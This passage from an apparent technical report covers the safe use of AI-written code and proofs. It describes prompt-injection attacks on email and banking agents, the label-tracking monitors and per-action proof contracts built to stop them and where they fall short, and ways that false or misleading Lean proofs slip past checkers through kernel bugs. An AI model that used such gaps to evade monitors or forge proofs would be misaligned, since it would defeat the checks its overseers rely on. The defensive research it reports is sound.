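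4. If the check succeeds, the recipient can run the program any number of times without further checks.

In one of Necula and Lee's examples, the kernel keeps a table in which each entry has a tag and a data word. A user's program may read its own entry, whose address is in register r0, but may write the data word only if the tag is not zero. A suitable program is:

```
LDQ r1, 0(r0)    # load the tag
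BEQ r1, 1        # if it is zero, skip the next instruction
STQ r2, 8(r0)    # write to the data word
RET
```

Each load adds the requirement that its address is readable, each store adds the requirement that its address is writable, and each branch adds a condition. The formula is therefore

readable(r0) and (tag ≠ 0 ⇒ writable(r0 + 8))

The precondition guarantees both parts, so the proof is short. Without the branch, the formula would require the data word to be writable regardless of the tag, and no proof would exist.

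If someone alters the code in transit, the recipient computes a different formula and the old proof normally fails. If the proof still succeeds, the altered program is also safe. The recipient therefore doesn't need to trust the supplier, only its own policy and the programs that compute the formula and check the proof.

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, which select the network messages that a program receives. Checking each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters ran faster than filters made with three other safe methods. A tool found these proofs automatically, but Necula and Lee considered proof generation a serious obstacle to wider use. Khachaturov recommends the approach for AI-written programs because the AI model can also write the proof.

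### Bytecode checkers and sandboxes

Some systems, such as Java's bytecode verifier and the eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, accept programs without a proof and analyse them on arrival. This is easier for the supplier, but the checker has to find the argument for safety as well as check it, so it is larger and more likely to contain mistakes. Claude, for example, exposed more than a hundred errors in the eBPF verifier.

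A sandbox lets a program run but confines its effects. In software fault isolation, a tool adds instructions to the machine code before it runs. These instructions check or change addresses so that the program cannot reach memory outside its own area. WebAssembly, a bytecode format for browsers and servers, also confines each program to its own memory. Khachaturov suggests running untrusted AI-written functions in WebAssembly, with no network or file access unless someone explicitly grants it.

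A sandbox would not fix the bug in the agent's original header function. WebAssembly addresses normally have 32 bits, so with off = 2³² − 16 and len = 32, the address wraps round as well and the copy starts 16 bytes before the file. The sandbox protects the rest of the computer, but if those 16 bytes belong to another customer's document in the same sandbox, they end up in the output. Giving each customer a separate sandbox would prevent this.

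The sandbox is part of the trusted computing base unless someone proves that it works, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for unverified programs on xv6.

### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A run-time monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a rule. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only the current run up to the present, so it cannot account for other possible runs or what the program might do later. Monitors that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some further properties.

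Monitors cannot enforce every safety property either. "Nobody waits more than ten seconds" is a safety property, but a monitor cannot enforce it because it cannot stop time from passing. A monitor can enforce a limit on the number of steps a program takes, because it can stop the program before it exceeds the limit.

Noninterference compares different runs, so a monitor cannot enforce exactly that property. It can enforce a stricter safety property that implies it. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file, which requires a monitor with two states:

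| Current state | Program reads a file | Program sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No file read | Allow, and change state | Allow |
| File read | Allow | Stop the program |

The rule keeps the file's contents out of later messages, but it also blocks harmless messages. It works only if the program cannot tamper with the monitor and the monitor recognises every way to read a file or send a message. Schneider warns that some of these ways may be buried deep in the system.

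### Labels on an agent's data

The main external threat to AI agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An agent that handles correspondence has to read files and send messages, so Schneider's rule would make it useless. Information-flow control is more selective because it attaches labels to data. *SPA* (2026) explains that confidentiality labels record how sensitive the data is and integrity labels record how much to trust it.

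Suppose there are two labels, S for secret and U for untrusted, and anything computed from labelled data inherits its labels. A user asks an agent to deal with new emails, and one from a stranger contains hidden instructions for the agent to send a private file to the stranger's address.

| Step | Labels on the conversation afterwards |
|---|---|
| The user makes the request | None |
| The agent reads the email | U |
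| The model obeys the email and opens the private file | U and S |
| The model asks to send the file to the stranger | The send tool refuses |

The tool's policy requires a trusted recipient address, but the model wrote this address in a conversation labelled U. The check does not depend on the email's wording, so a more persuasive injection would also fail.

The tool would also refuse if the user had asked the agent to read the emails and then send the file to her lawyer. The model would write the lawyer's address after reading the emails, so the address would carry the label U even though the emails did not influence it. Researchers call this spread of unnecessary labels "label creep".

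Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sightline* that 12% to 14% of the inputs to language models in open-source programs had no effect on the output. Their tool estimates which inputs the model used by examining its attention, the part of its computation that moves information between words. It then drops the labels of the rest. When set to miss about 1% of real influences, the tool removed about half of the unnecessary labels in an agent. The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used to set up the tool, and an attacker can write inputs that differ from them.

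### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, introduced by Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, reduces label creep by planning the task before reading untrusted data. One model receives only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and other untrusted data, and can return values but not call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks the labels and checks them at each tool call. In the example, the first model takes the lawyer's address from the request, so the address is not labelled U. The stranger's instructions reach only the second model, which cannot send anything.

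Garby and colleagues found gaps in this tracking. Untrusted text counted as trusted once it was inserted into a longer string. The interpreter also raised a variable's label only when the program changed the variable, although leaving it unchanged can reveal a secret too. The leaky retry loop mentioned earlier was part of CaMeL and ran outside the interpreter. CaMeL has no soundness theorem, and trying to prove one would probably have exposed these gaps.

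FIDES, another system from 2025, does have a noninterference theorem, but only for one fixed agent loop. Its secrecy guarantee does not cover secrets that affect which instructions run. Two later systems, TypeGuard and tacit, express their policies in the type systems of Haskell and Scala, so an established compiler checks the agent's code before it runs.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, an agent language with a noninterference theorem that covers every program, including code that a model writes during the run. The interpreter is a Lean program, and the researchers proved that it follows the language's definition.

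A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that an observer sees outcome x under two different secrets. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs hang or stop at a policy violation. The theorem guarantees that some ω exists for which

μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x, and the sum of all ω(x) ≤ 1

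A program that prints a secret bit fails this condition. It prints 0 under one secret and 1 under the other, each with probability 1, so ω would have to add up to 2. The guarantee is termination-insensitive, so a program that prints "done" if the bit is 0 and hangs if it is 1 meets the condition, with ω = μ, even though anyone who notices the hang learns the bit.

The researchers also proved that half the sum of the differences |μ(x) − ν(x)|, which measures this kind of leak, is at most the average probability that a run does not finish. If 2% of runs fail to finish under each secret, the measure is at most 0.02, and if every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities are identical.

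Some tasks require untrusted data to influence an action, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. LLMbda has an instruction, `endorse`, that marks an untrusted value as trusted, so a reviewer can find every place where a program does this. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing data cannot leak secrets. A program can also restrict what it endorses. For example, if a model sorts an email into one of eight categories and the program endorses only the category, the sender controls at most three bits of trusted data.

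#### Security and completed tasks

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in LLMbda and compared it with CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark. There were 16 tasks with nine attacks on each, and the researchers ran everything three times. The results with GPT-5.2 were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks resisted |
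|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 281 of 432 | 430 of 432 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 of 48 | 70 of 233 | 231 of 231 |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 of 48 | 96 of 135 | 239 of 240 |

Some CaMeL runs under attack did not finish, so CaMeL's totals are smaller. Even without policy checks, CaMeL resisted almost every attack. For 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, a plan made before reading any untrusted data would never contain the action the attacker wanted. The benchmark is therefore a poor test of how much protection label checking adds. The theorem is useful mainly because it also covers attacks nobody has tried.

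The effect of checking on task completion is clearer. Policy checks reduced CaMeL's completed tasks from 32 to 18, and TypeGuard's from 15 to 8 out of 21 on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Randori avoided such a large loss partly by endorsing data. Without that ability, it completed 30 tasks with Qwen3.7-plus instead of 36. But each of these completion rates is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, because there were only 16 different tasks.

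### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

Noninterference also forbids disclosures that the user wants, such as a calendar assistant sharing its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if injections reveal only what the attacker could have learnt from the reference agent. The injection "send your calendar" is then acceptable because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same information, but an injection that obtains a password reset code is a leak.

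Dongol proved in Isabelle/HOL that a simple monitor called a fence makes any fixed plan relatively secure. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker cannot observe timing. The fence has to come before the first untrusted read. Withdrawing the tools after the agent reads an email but before it opens a secret file is too late, because the agent's memory may already contain other secrets.

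A fence prevents the agent from replying to what it has read. Asking the user to approve each message is more flexible, but the approval must cover the exact message, because a general approval to use the send tool once would also permit an injected message.

### Policies that depend on uncertain facts

A policy may depend on something uncertain, such as whether a document contains personal data. Monitors usually convert a classifier's probability into a yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead calculates an upper bound on the probability that an action breaks the policy, and blocks the action if the bound is too high.

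In their example, an agent redacts one file, combines it with a second and sends the result to an outside company. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the probability of a leak is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

But the tool may fail on exactly the kind of data that the first file contains, which raises that file's contribution from 0.09 to 0.1. The two risks may also never occur together, so the worst case is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A company that blocks actions with a risk of 30% or more would block this one only if it used the worst case. Similarly, redacting a file twice seems to cut the failure rate to 1%, but if the tool misses the same names both times, the rate is still 10%.

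The exact worst case takes too long to compute for complicated runs, because the number of combinations doubles with each uncertain fact. The method considers facts only singly and in pairs, and the researchers proved that it never underestimates the risk. They tested it on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 records of agents using tools. With the risk limit set at 50%, it blocked every action whose worst-case risk exceeded it and no others. A method that assumed the facts were independent caught only 70.2% of such actions in the shell sequences and 91.9% in the agent records. Each check took about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

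These figures measure agreement with the exact calculation, not actual leaks or completed tasks. The researchers generated the probabilities at random and excluded the most complicated cases. The guarantee assumes that attackers cannot make the redaction tool or classifier fail more often. On long runs the bound can approach 100%, which would block almost everything. The method also needs a description of how each command moves data, which is hard to provide for agents that write their own scripts.

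### A proof for each action

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to individual actions. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock. With each tool call, it must supply a Lean proof that the call keeps to an agreed contract, whatever the tool returns. The Airlock works out the statement to be proved, checks the proof, and only then makes the call.

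In their example, a travel agency's agent arranges a three-night trip for a family. It may commit at most €2,000, book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. Once it has committed €900, it cannot prove that a €1,200 booking stays within the budget, because the total would be €2,100. If an email instructs it to send the passport to another address, it cannot prove that this is allowed either, so the Airlock does not need to recognise the email as an attack. The agent may choose any combination of bookings that it can prove complies with these rules.

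The researchers proved that the contract holds for every agent, including malicious ones. The family still has to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what the tools do. A model agreed on in advance rates the hotels, and the contract treats its ratings as true. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes attaching to each action a cryptographic certificate that others could check without repeating the computation.

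### Harm within the rules

Confinement does not prevent harm through actions that the rules allow. Across three models and 1,296 attacked runs, Randori failed twice, both times on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent had to endorse the file to do the task, and the labels could not distinguish a genuine bill from a false one. Dongol's theorem covers only leaks, so a confined agent that obeys an injection may still give its user a false summary of an email.

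The guarantees also depend on people assigning the right labels. If a developer labels a shared folder as trusted although outsiders can add files to it, an injection in one of those files is treated as trusted. The noninterference theorem still holds, but the send tool accepts an address that the attacker chose.

The policy can also be wrong, and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing a contract does not correct its errors. The formulas in their travel contract do not specify a destination, so an agent could satisfy them and still book the family into hotels in three different cities.

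## Checking that a proof is valid

The Airlock lets an agent act whenever Lean accepts its proof, so an agent that could get a false proof accepted could break any contract. Other machine-checked guarantees also depend on their checkers. Lean's manual therefore advises treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, meaning they may exploit bugs or misrepresent what they prove.

### An acceptance procedure

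Someone who receives a proof from an AI system can check it in five steps:

1. Build the submitted files in a sandbox and export the finished proof as plain data.
2. Compare the theorem statement, and every definition it uses, with a copy that the AI system could not edit.
3. List every axiom and placeholder that the proof relies on, and reject any that are not on a short approved list.
4. Replay the exported proof in a fresh kernel, in a process that has run none of the submitted code.
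5. Replay it again in a checker that other people wrote independently.

Lean's *Comparator* tool automates all five steps, although the last is optional. Mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed a similar test for AI-written Lean code in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He asks whether the formal statement matches the claim, the code compiles, it uses only the standard axioms, and a second kernel agrees.

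The build needs a sandbox because Lean runs code from the submitted files while building them. That code could delete files or alter the trusted copy of the statement, so Comparator's guarantee applies only if nobody has already built the submission outside a sandbox. Some services do not isolate submissions this way. The documentation for Axiom Math's *verify proof* warns that a creative adversary could make an invalid proof appear valid, and recommends other tools for untrusted code.

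Compiling a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it. He made no claims about the proof before then.

### What a successful build can hide

A successful build rules out syntax errors and failed proof steps, but it can still be misleading. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates this with one legitimate file and six misleading ones. Five of the six appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and the other that 1 is prime, yet all of them build successfully.

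| How the file misleads | Axiom report | Replay in Lean's kernel | Second checker, nanoda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declares 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | Lists the axiom | Accepts | Refuses |
| Leaves a placeholder instead of a proof | Lists the placeholder | Accepts | Refuses |
| Switches off the kernel's check | Lists nothing | Rejects | Fails |
| Uses a number system with only one number | Lists a standard axiom | Accepts | Accepts |
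| Redefines the plus sign | Lists nothing | Accepts | Accepts |
| Defines "prime" without requiring at least 2 | Lists a standard axiom | Accepts | Accepts |

Nanoda rejected the first two files because Sonny had configured it to allow only Lean's standard axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so replaying a proof that depends on a false axiom reveals no error. The axiom report showed no problem in the third file because the false theorem had entered Lean's records without any check, and only a replay exposed it.

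The last three files contain valid proofs of misleading statements. In a system whose only number is 0, both 2 + 2 and 5 are other names for 0, so they are equal and any kernel would accept the proof. An agent that could edit the definitions behind the header function's φ could similarly change the plus sign to mean wrapping addition, which would let the original faulty function pass.

Comparator prevents the agent from doing this by comparing the submission with a trusted copy. If the trusted copy uses the ordinary plus sign, Comparator rejects a submission that defines the sign differently. But if the trusted copy contains the faulty definition of "prime", the submission will match it, and only a reader can notice the mistake.

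A person also has to read any definition that the trusted copy leaves for the AI system to fill in. Comparator's documentation gives the example of a challenge to decide the Riemann hypothesis by supplying an equivalent statement. The expected answer is "true" or "false", but an AI system could submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, which is trivially equivalent. Likewise, an AI system asked for a limit on a function's running time could choose one so large that it offers no protection against denial of service.

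Reading the definitions can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. That argument is much weaker for a security property, because a φ that is too loose is easy to prove.

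Formal statements often differ from the claims they accompany, even when nobody is trying to deceive. Of 290 OpenAI results published with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the website went beyond what the files proved.

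### Axioms and skipped steps

Lean has three standard axioms and a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. Unfinished proofs also appear in the list, even if they are in another file that the theorem uses. The command is part of the user interface and may have bugs, so Rute (2025) argued that a checking tool should not rely on it. Comparator inspects the exported proof instead.

A proof's axiom list can also reveal problems less obvious than a false axiom. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents a very short false proof that received Lean's usual check marks. The proof used native evaluation, in which Lean runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom. In one extreme case, the compiled version of a text function gave a different result from the function's logical definition. Combining the two results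 gave a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. However, the axiom list showed a fourth axiom for the native evaluation. The Lean team has since fixed the function.

Comparator's usual list of approved axioms would have excluded this proof. The list also excludes proofs that use native evaluation in good faith to save time. External checkers cannot check those proofs because the checkers do not have Lean's compiler.

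The list of axioms a proof relies on may change between Lean versions. Artificial Wasteland found that the same one-line theorem relied on two of the three standard axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and all three in 4.36.0, because the new release used a different proof of a supporting fact. A reviewer should therefore approve a set of axioms rather than require the list to stay the same.

### Bugs in the kernels

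A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. Such bugs used to be rare in Lean. According to *Lean4Lean* (2024), nobody reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous major version, during its release history. In 2026 AI models became good at finding them. In March, researchers using Claude found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant used for Anthropic's library proofs and the xv6 proof.

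Some Rocq flaws also affect its equivalent of the axiom report. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how Rocq can keep skipping a consistency check after the end of the part of a file that disabled it. Rocq then reports that the check is on and that a proof of a false statement has no assumptions. The flaw affects versions up to 9.2.0, and no fix was available in August 2026. Until it is fixed, a cautious reviewer could reject any submission that disables the check, even temporarily. OSV's *CVE-2026-72704* describes a fault in the test for whether a recursive definition always finishes. The published demonstration needs two extra axioms, so checking against a strict list of approved axioms would rule it out.

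#### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) recounts that three days later Kiran Gopinathan traced the error to a kernel bug and reduced the "disproof" to a short proof of a contradiction. De Moura's team proposed a fix within an hour of the report and released a corrected version of Lean the same day.

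The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated data types. Lean's ordinary input language checks that part, but code in a submitted file can send a definition directly to the kernel. Some users suggested restricting such code. De Moura rejected this because an attacker could also write Lean's stored files directly, so the kernel itself has to reject bad definitions.

*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same flaw to prove that 0 = 1. Listing the proof's axioms did not expose the error because the report was empty, and replaying the proof did not expose it because the replay used the same faulty kernel. Comparator was vulnerable for the same reason when it ran only Lean's kernel.

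#### Which checks caught the other bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several that the Lean team fixed that summer. Patrick Hulin had found an earlier one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the team fixed it on 22 July (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found more with the company's internal models. The release notes for 10 August (Lean, 2026) and 21 August (Lean, 2026) describe the repairs.

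| Fixed in 2026 | Fault in Lean's kernel | Result of other checks |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Missing check on one kind of definition | Comparator was not affected |
| 28 July | Missing check in complicated data types (the Collatz bug) | Comparator was affected, but the current version of nanoda did not have the bug |
| 10 August | Several programming mistakes, not all of them exploitable | Nanoda caught all of those that Selsam found, including one that affected Comparator |
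| 21 August | Comparisons whose results depended on earlier comparisons | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 21 August | A mistake in deciding which terms are propositions | Nanoda accepted the false proof, but another checker, lean4lean, probably does not have the bug |

In this table, "Comparator" means the tool used with only Lean's own kernel. The July 22 bug did not affect it because an attack had to run in the same process as the kernel, and Comparator keeps submitted code out of that process. This isolation does not protect against a bug that the exported proof can trigger by itself. The August releases also fixed memory faults in Lean's runtime, the code that supports running Lean programs.

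These bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they are unlikely to have made honest proofs invalid. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. For now, AI-written work is therefore much more likely to contain a wrong statement or an extra assumption than to exploit a kernel bug. Kernel bugs matter most when someone has a strong motive to forge a proof, for example to get malicious code past an automatic check.

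### Several independent checkers

A false proof that has to pass several checkers must exploit a bug in each of them. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable bug in each of two checkers, and the bugs are unrelated, the chance of finding one in both is 1%. Checkers written in different programming languages also don't rely on the same compiler. But all the checkers implement the same logic, so if Lean's logic were inconsistent, every checker could accept a contradiction.

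Different checkers may also have related bugs. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because it followed the official kernel's code for data types. Nanoda is a separate program written in Rust, but its author and the Lean team once made the same mistake about propositions.

The Collatz proof passed both the official kernel and an older version of nanoda because of two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel skipped part of the data type. Nanoda examined that part, but the older version didn't check a name inside one kind of expression. Kumar's proof put an expression of that kind there, so both programs accepted it. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week before Gopinathan reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

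Anyone who relies on a second checker therefore has to keep it current, and should recheck important proofs after a soundness fix. Lean 4.35.0, released in October, makes this easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command, `lake check`, that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. The `--paranoid` option also runs four additional kernels. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for testing checkers, had 36 checkers by December.

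#### Checkers with proofs of their own

Two of the four additional kernels are themselves verified. Claude wrote con-leche in Lean, under close supervision by Breitner, and proved that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a proof of one, provided the set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof". Con-leche does not protect against misleading definitions, since the proof that 1 is "prime" under Sonny's definition is consistent.

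Relying on the proof about con-leche is somewhat circular, because Lean's official kernel checked it. Lean's compiler or runtime could also introduce an error when con-leche runs. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would then probably get through only if there were one bug in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's.

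Con-leche is also fast. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. After an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, people used con-leche to check it. But de Moura warns that the current method, exporting whole projects, does not scale to the largest ones, such as a repository of more than 50 million lines. Checkers will need to be able to recheck only the parts that have changed.

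### Trusting an SMT solver

Tools such as Dafny and Verus usually produce no proof that a second checker could replay. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the program, but when the SMT solver reports that none exists, the tool normally accepts that result without checking it. A bug in the solver could therefore make a faulty program pass.

The first three steps of the acceptance procedure still apply. A reviewer can build the code in a sandbox, compare its contracts with trusted copies, and reject any command that skips a proof. But the reviewer cannot replay the proof and can only run the tool again, preferably with a second solver if the tool supports one. Agreement between solvers is useful evidence, but both receive formulas from the same translator, so a translation error could make both results wrong.

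Some solvers can produce a certificate, a detailed record of why no counterexample exists. A much simpler program can then check that certificate. A forum discussion among Rocq users, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, recommends such solvers for this reason.

Lean's `bv_decide` tactic works this way for formulas about fixed-width numbers. It could, for example, prove the bounds property of the corrected header function. If off and len are first extended from 32 to 64 bits, their sum cannot wrap, so 64-bit arithmetic gives the same answer as ordinary whole-number arithmetic. The tactic translates the problem into true-or-false variables and passes it to an external solver. Lean then checks the solver's certificate with an algorithm that has been proved correct, so a mistake by the solver cannot produce a false theorem.

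The tactic runs this check by native evaluation, because checking a long certificate inside the kernel would be slow. The resulting theorem therefore depends on Lean's compiler, and an independent kernel cannot recheck it. Lean's manual describes this use of native evaluation as generally trustworthy, because the compiled code is fixed and its developers have vetted it. A reviewer who accepts such proofs has to allow the extra axiom for this tactic but still reject native evaluation of code the AI system supplied.

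## Finding what a proof leaves out

A valid proof against a good φ can still leave most of a product unproved. The verification boundary separates the code a proof covers from the code it assumes is correct. Attackers can look for bugs on either side, so anyone who relies on a proof needs to know where the boundary is.

### Drawing the boundary

One way to find the boundary is to follow an attacker's input through the finished product, from its arrival to its last effect, and ask at each step which theorem covers the code. Any code that no theorem covers goes on a list, along with everything the theorems take for granted. For a program built around the Verus version of the header function, the list might begin like this:

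| What to list | Where to look | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved modules | Shipped files without contracts, and modules that the build tells the checker to skip | The code that opens the file and sends the reply |
| Assumed libraries | Functions whose contracts the checker accepts without proof | Rust's vector library |
| Runtime | Code that the build adds to every program | The memory allocator |
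| Compiler and translators | Every tool between the source and the binary | Verus's translation into formulas, and the Rust compiler |
| Hardware model | The processor description, or the lack of one | A processor that executes every instruction correctly |
| Excluded attacker powers | Differences between the threat model and φ | Measuring how long the function takes |

The last row takes the most thought, because no file records a power that nobody considered.

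### lean-zip

Ten AI agents built and proved lean-zip, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression library that can also open ZIP and tar archives. One of its main theorems is, in ordinary notation:

for every byte array d smaller than 2³⁰ bytes and every compression level v: decompress(compress(d, v)) = ok(d)

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes Kiran Gopinathan's test of lean-zip. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the Claude agent testing the code would not know it had been verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime and a denial-of-service bug in lean-zip's archive parser, but no memory errors in lean-zip's own code.

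Both flaws begin with the compressed size that a ZIP file records for an entry. The parser calls the runtime to read that many bytes without checking the number against the size of the file. If a 156-byte file lists an entry's compressed size as several exabytes, the program runs out of memory and stops. The ordinary `unzip` program checks the size first.

A claimed size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 is worse, because it makes the runtime overwrite memory. The runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records, the sum wraps round to 23, and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. It then reads the rest of the file into that space and past its end. This is the same mistake as in the header function, but in C++ code that every Lean program relies on. It was present in every version of Lean 4 up to a test build of 11 April 2026, and a fix was pending when Gopinathan wrote.

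The theorem remains true despite both flaws. It doesn't cover archives, files or memory allocation, and it applies `decompress` only to the output of lean-zip's own compressor, whereas an attacker can supply any bytes. No theorems had been proved about the archive parser. An attempt to prove that the parser never requests more bytes than the file contains would have failed and exposed the missing check. Adding that check would stop ZIP files from triggering either flaw, but the runtime's faulty sum would still endanger other Lean programs.

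The lack of memory errors in lean-zip's own code is impressive, but it is due in large part to Lean being a memory-safe language. A Lean program with no theorems would probably have done well in the same test.

### Earlier tests of verified systems

Researchers had found the same pattern long before AI agents wrote proofs. CompCert is a C compiler with a Rocq proof that its output behaves as the source program requires. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it and other compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They found wrong results from every other compiler's optimiser, but none from CompCert's verified one after about six years of processor time. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in its front end, which had no proof at the time.

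"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports an error in CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, which doesn't fit in the 16 bits available. The description had no such limit, so the proof permitted the instruction. The assembler, a later and unverified tool, rejected it.

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three larger verified systems that keep data consistent across several servers, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the verified part to the network and disk, three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found none in the verified protocols.

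The proofs eliminated the bugs they covered, in the parts where other systems fail most often. The unproved code around the verified parts was small, but it still produced crashes and wrong answers.

### The libcrux dispute

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that verification did not catch in libcrux and hpke-rs, two Rust libraries from Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography. Nine were in unverified code and four were inside the verification boundary. The title is Kobeissi's term for the gap between what a project claims to have verified and what it has actually verified.

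Some of the nine are serious flaws. One routine gave wrong output on some processors, which caused decryption failures in the Signal messenger's new post-quantum encryption. Another flaw affects hpke-rs, which computes nonces from a 32-bit message counter. In release builds the counter wraps to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so the nonces start to repeat. Because AES-GCM and ChaCha20-Poly1305 encrypt using exclusive-or, an eavesdropper can then compare messages that share a nonce.

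#### Cryspen's reply

Kobeissi published the first findings on 5 February 2026. Cryspen's chief research scientist, Karthikeyan Bhargavan, answered a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He argues that verified libraries still have bugs, but nearly always in their unverified parts. He cites HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 135,000 lines of generated code and 1,800 lines of handwritten C, and most of the bugs users found were in the handwritten code. The team had found errors in the specifications twice in nine years.

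Bhargavan accepted responsibility for the wrong output, which came from a fallback routine that his test machines never ran. He also wrote that nobody had found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that every change to the code must pass verification again. The same day, Cryspen published an advisory, recorded by GCVE (2026), that lists fixes and credits Kobeissi with reporting two of the flaws. VulnCheck's *libcrux before 0.0.6 Cryptographic Implementation Bug Fixes* rates their severity as high, at 8.7 out of 10.

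#### Errors inside the boundary

Kobeissi's company answered with Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code*, which uses the name CE Labs for Cryspen. It describes three errors in the specification and proofs for ML-KEM, a post-quantum standard for agreeing on secret keys. The simplest concerns decompression, which turns a d-bit number x into a number below 3,329. The standard requires

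⌊(3,329 · x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Cryspen's specification added 1,664 instead of 2ᵈ⁻¹, a constant that belongs in the matching formula for compression. For d = 1, the standard turns 0 into 0 and 1 into 1,665, but the specification turned them into 832 and 2,496. (Symbolic Software overstates the error slightly when it reports a disagreement on every input. For d = 11, both formulas turn 0 into 0.)

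The Rust code used the right formula, so this error did not harm users. But it shows that nobody had completed the proof, because correct code cannot satisfy a wrong specification. The second error was similar, in that the specification for encryption omitted a conversion step that the Rust code performs.

The third was a false lemma, which stated that certain 12-bit numbers always fit in one bit. It went unnoticed because the default build configured the proof tool to accept slow modules without checking them. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no setting or script that turned these checks on. Cryspen's status page listed the lemma's module as fully verified, although a comment in the file described a weaker check.

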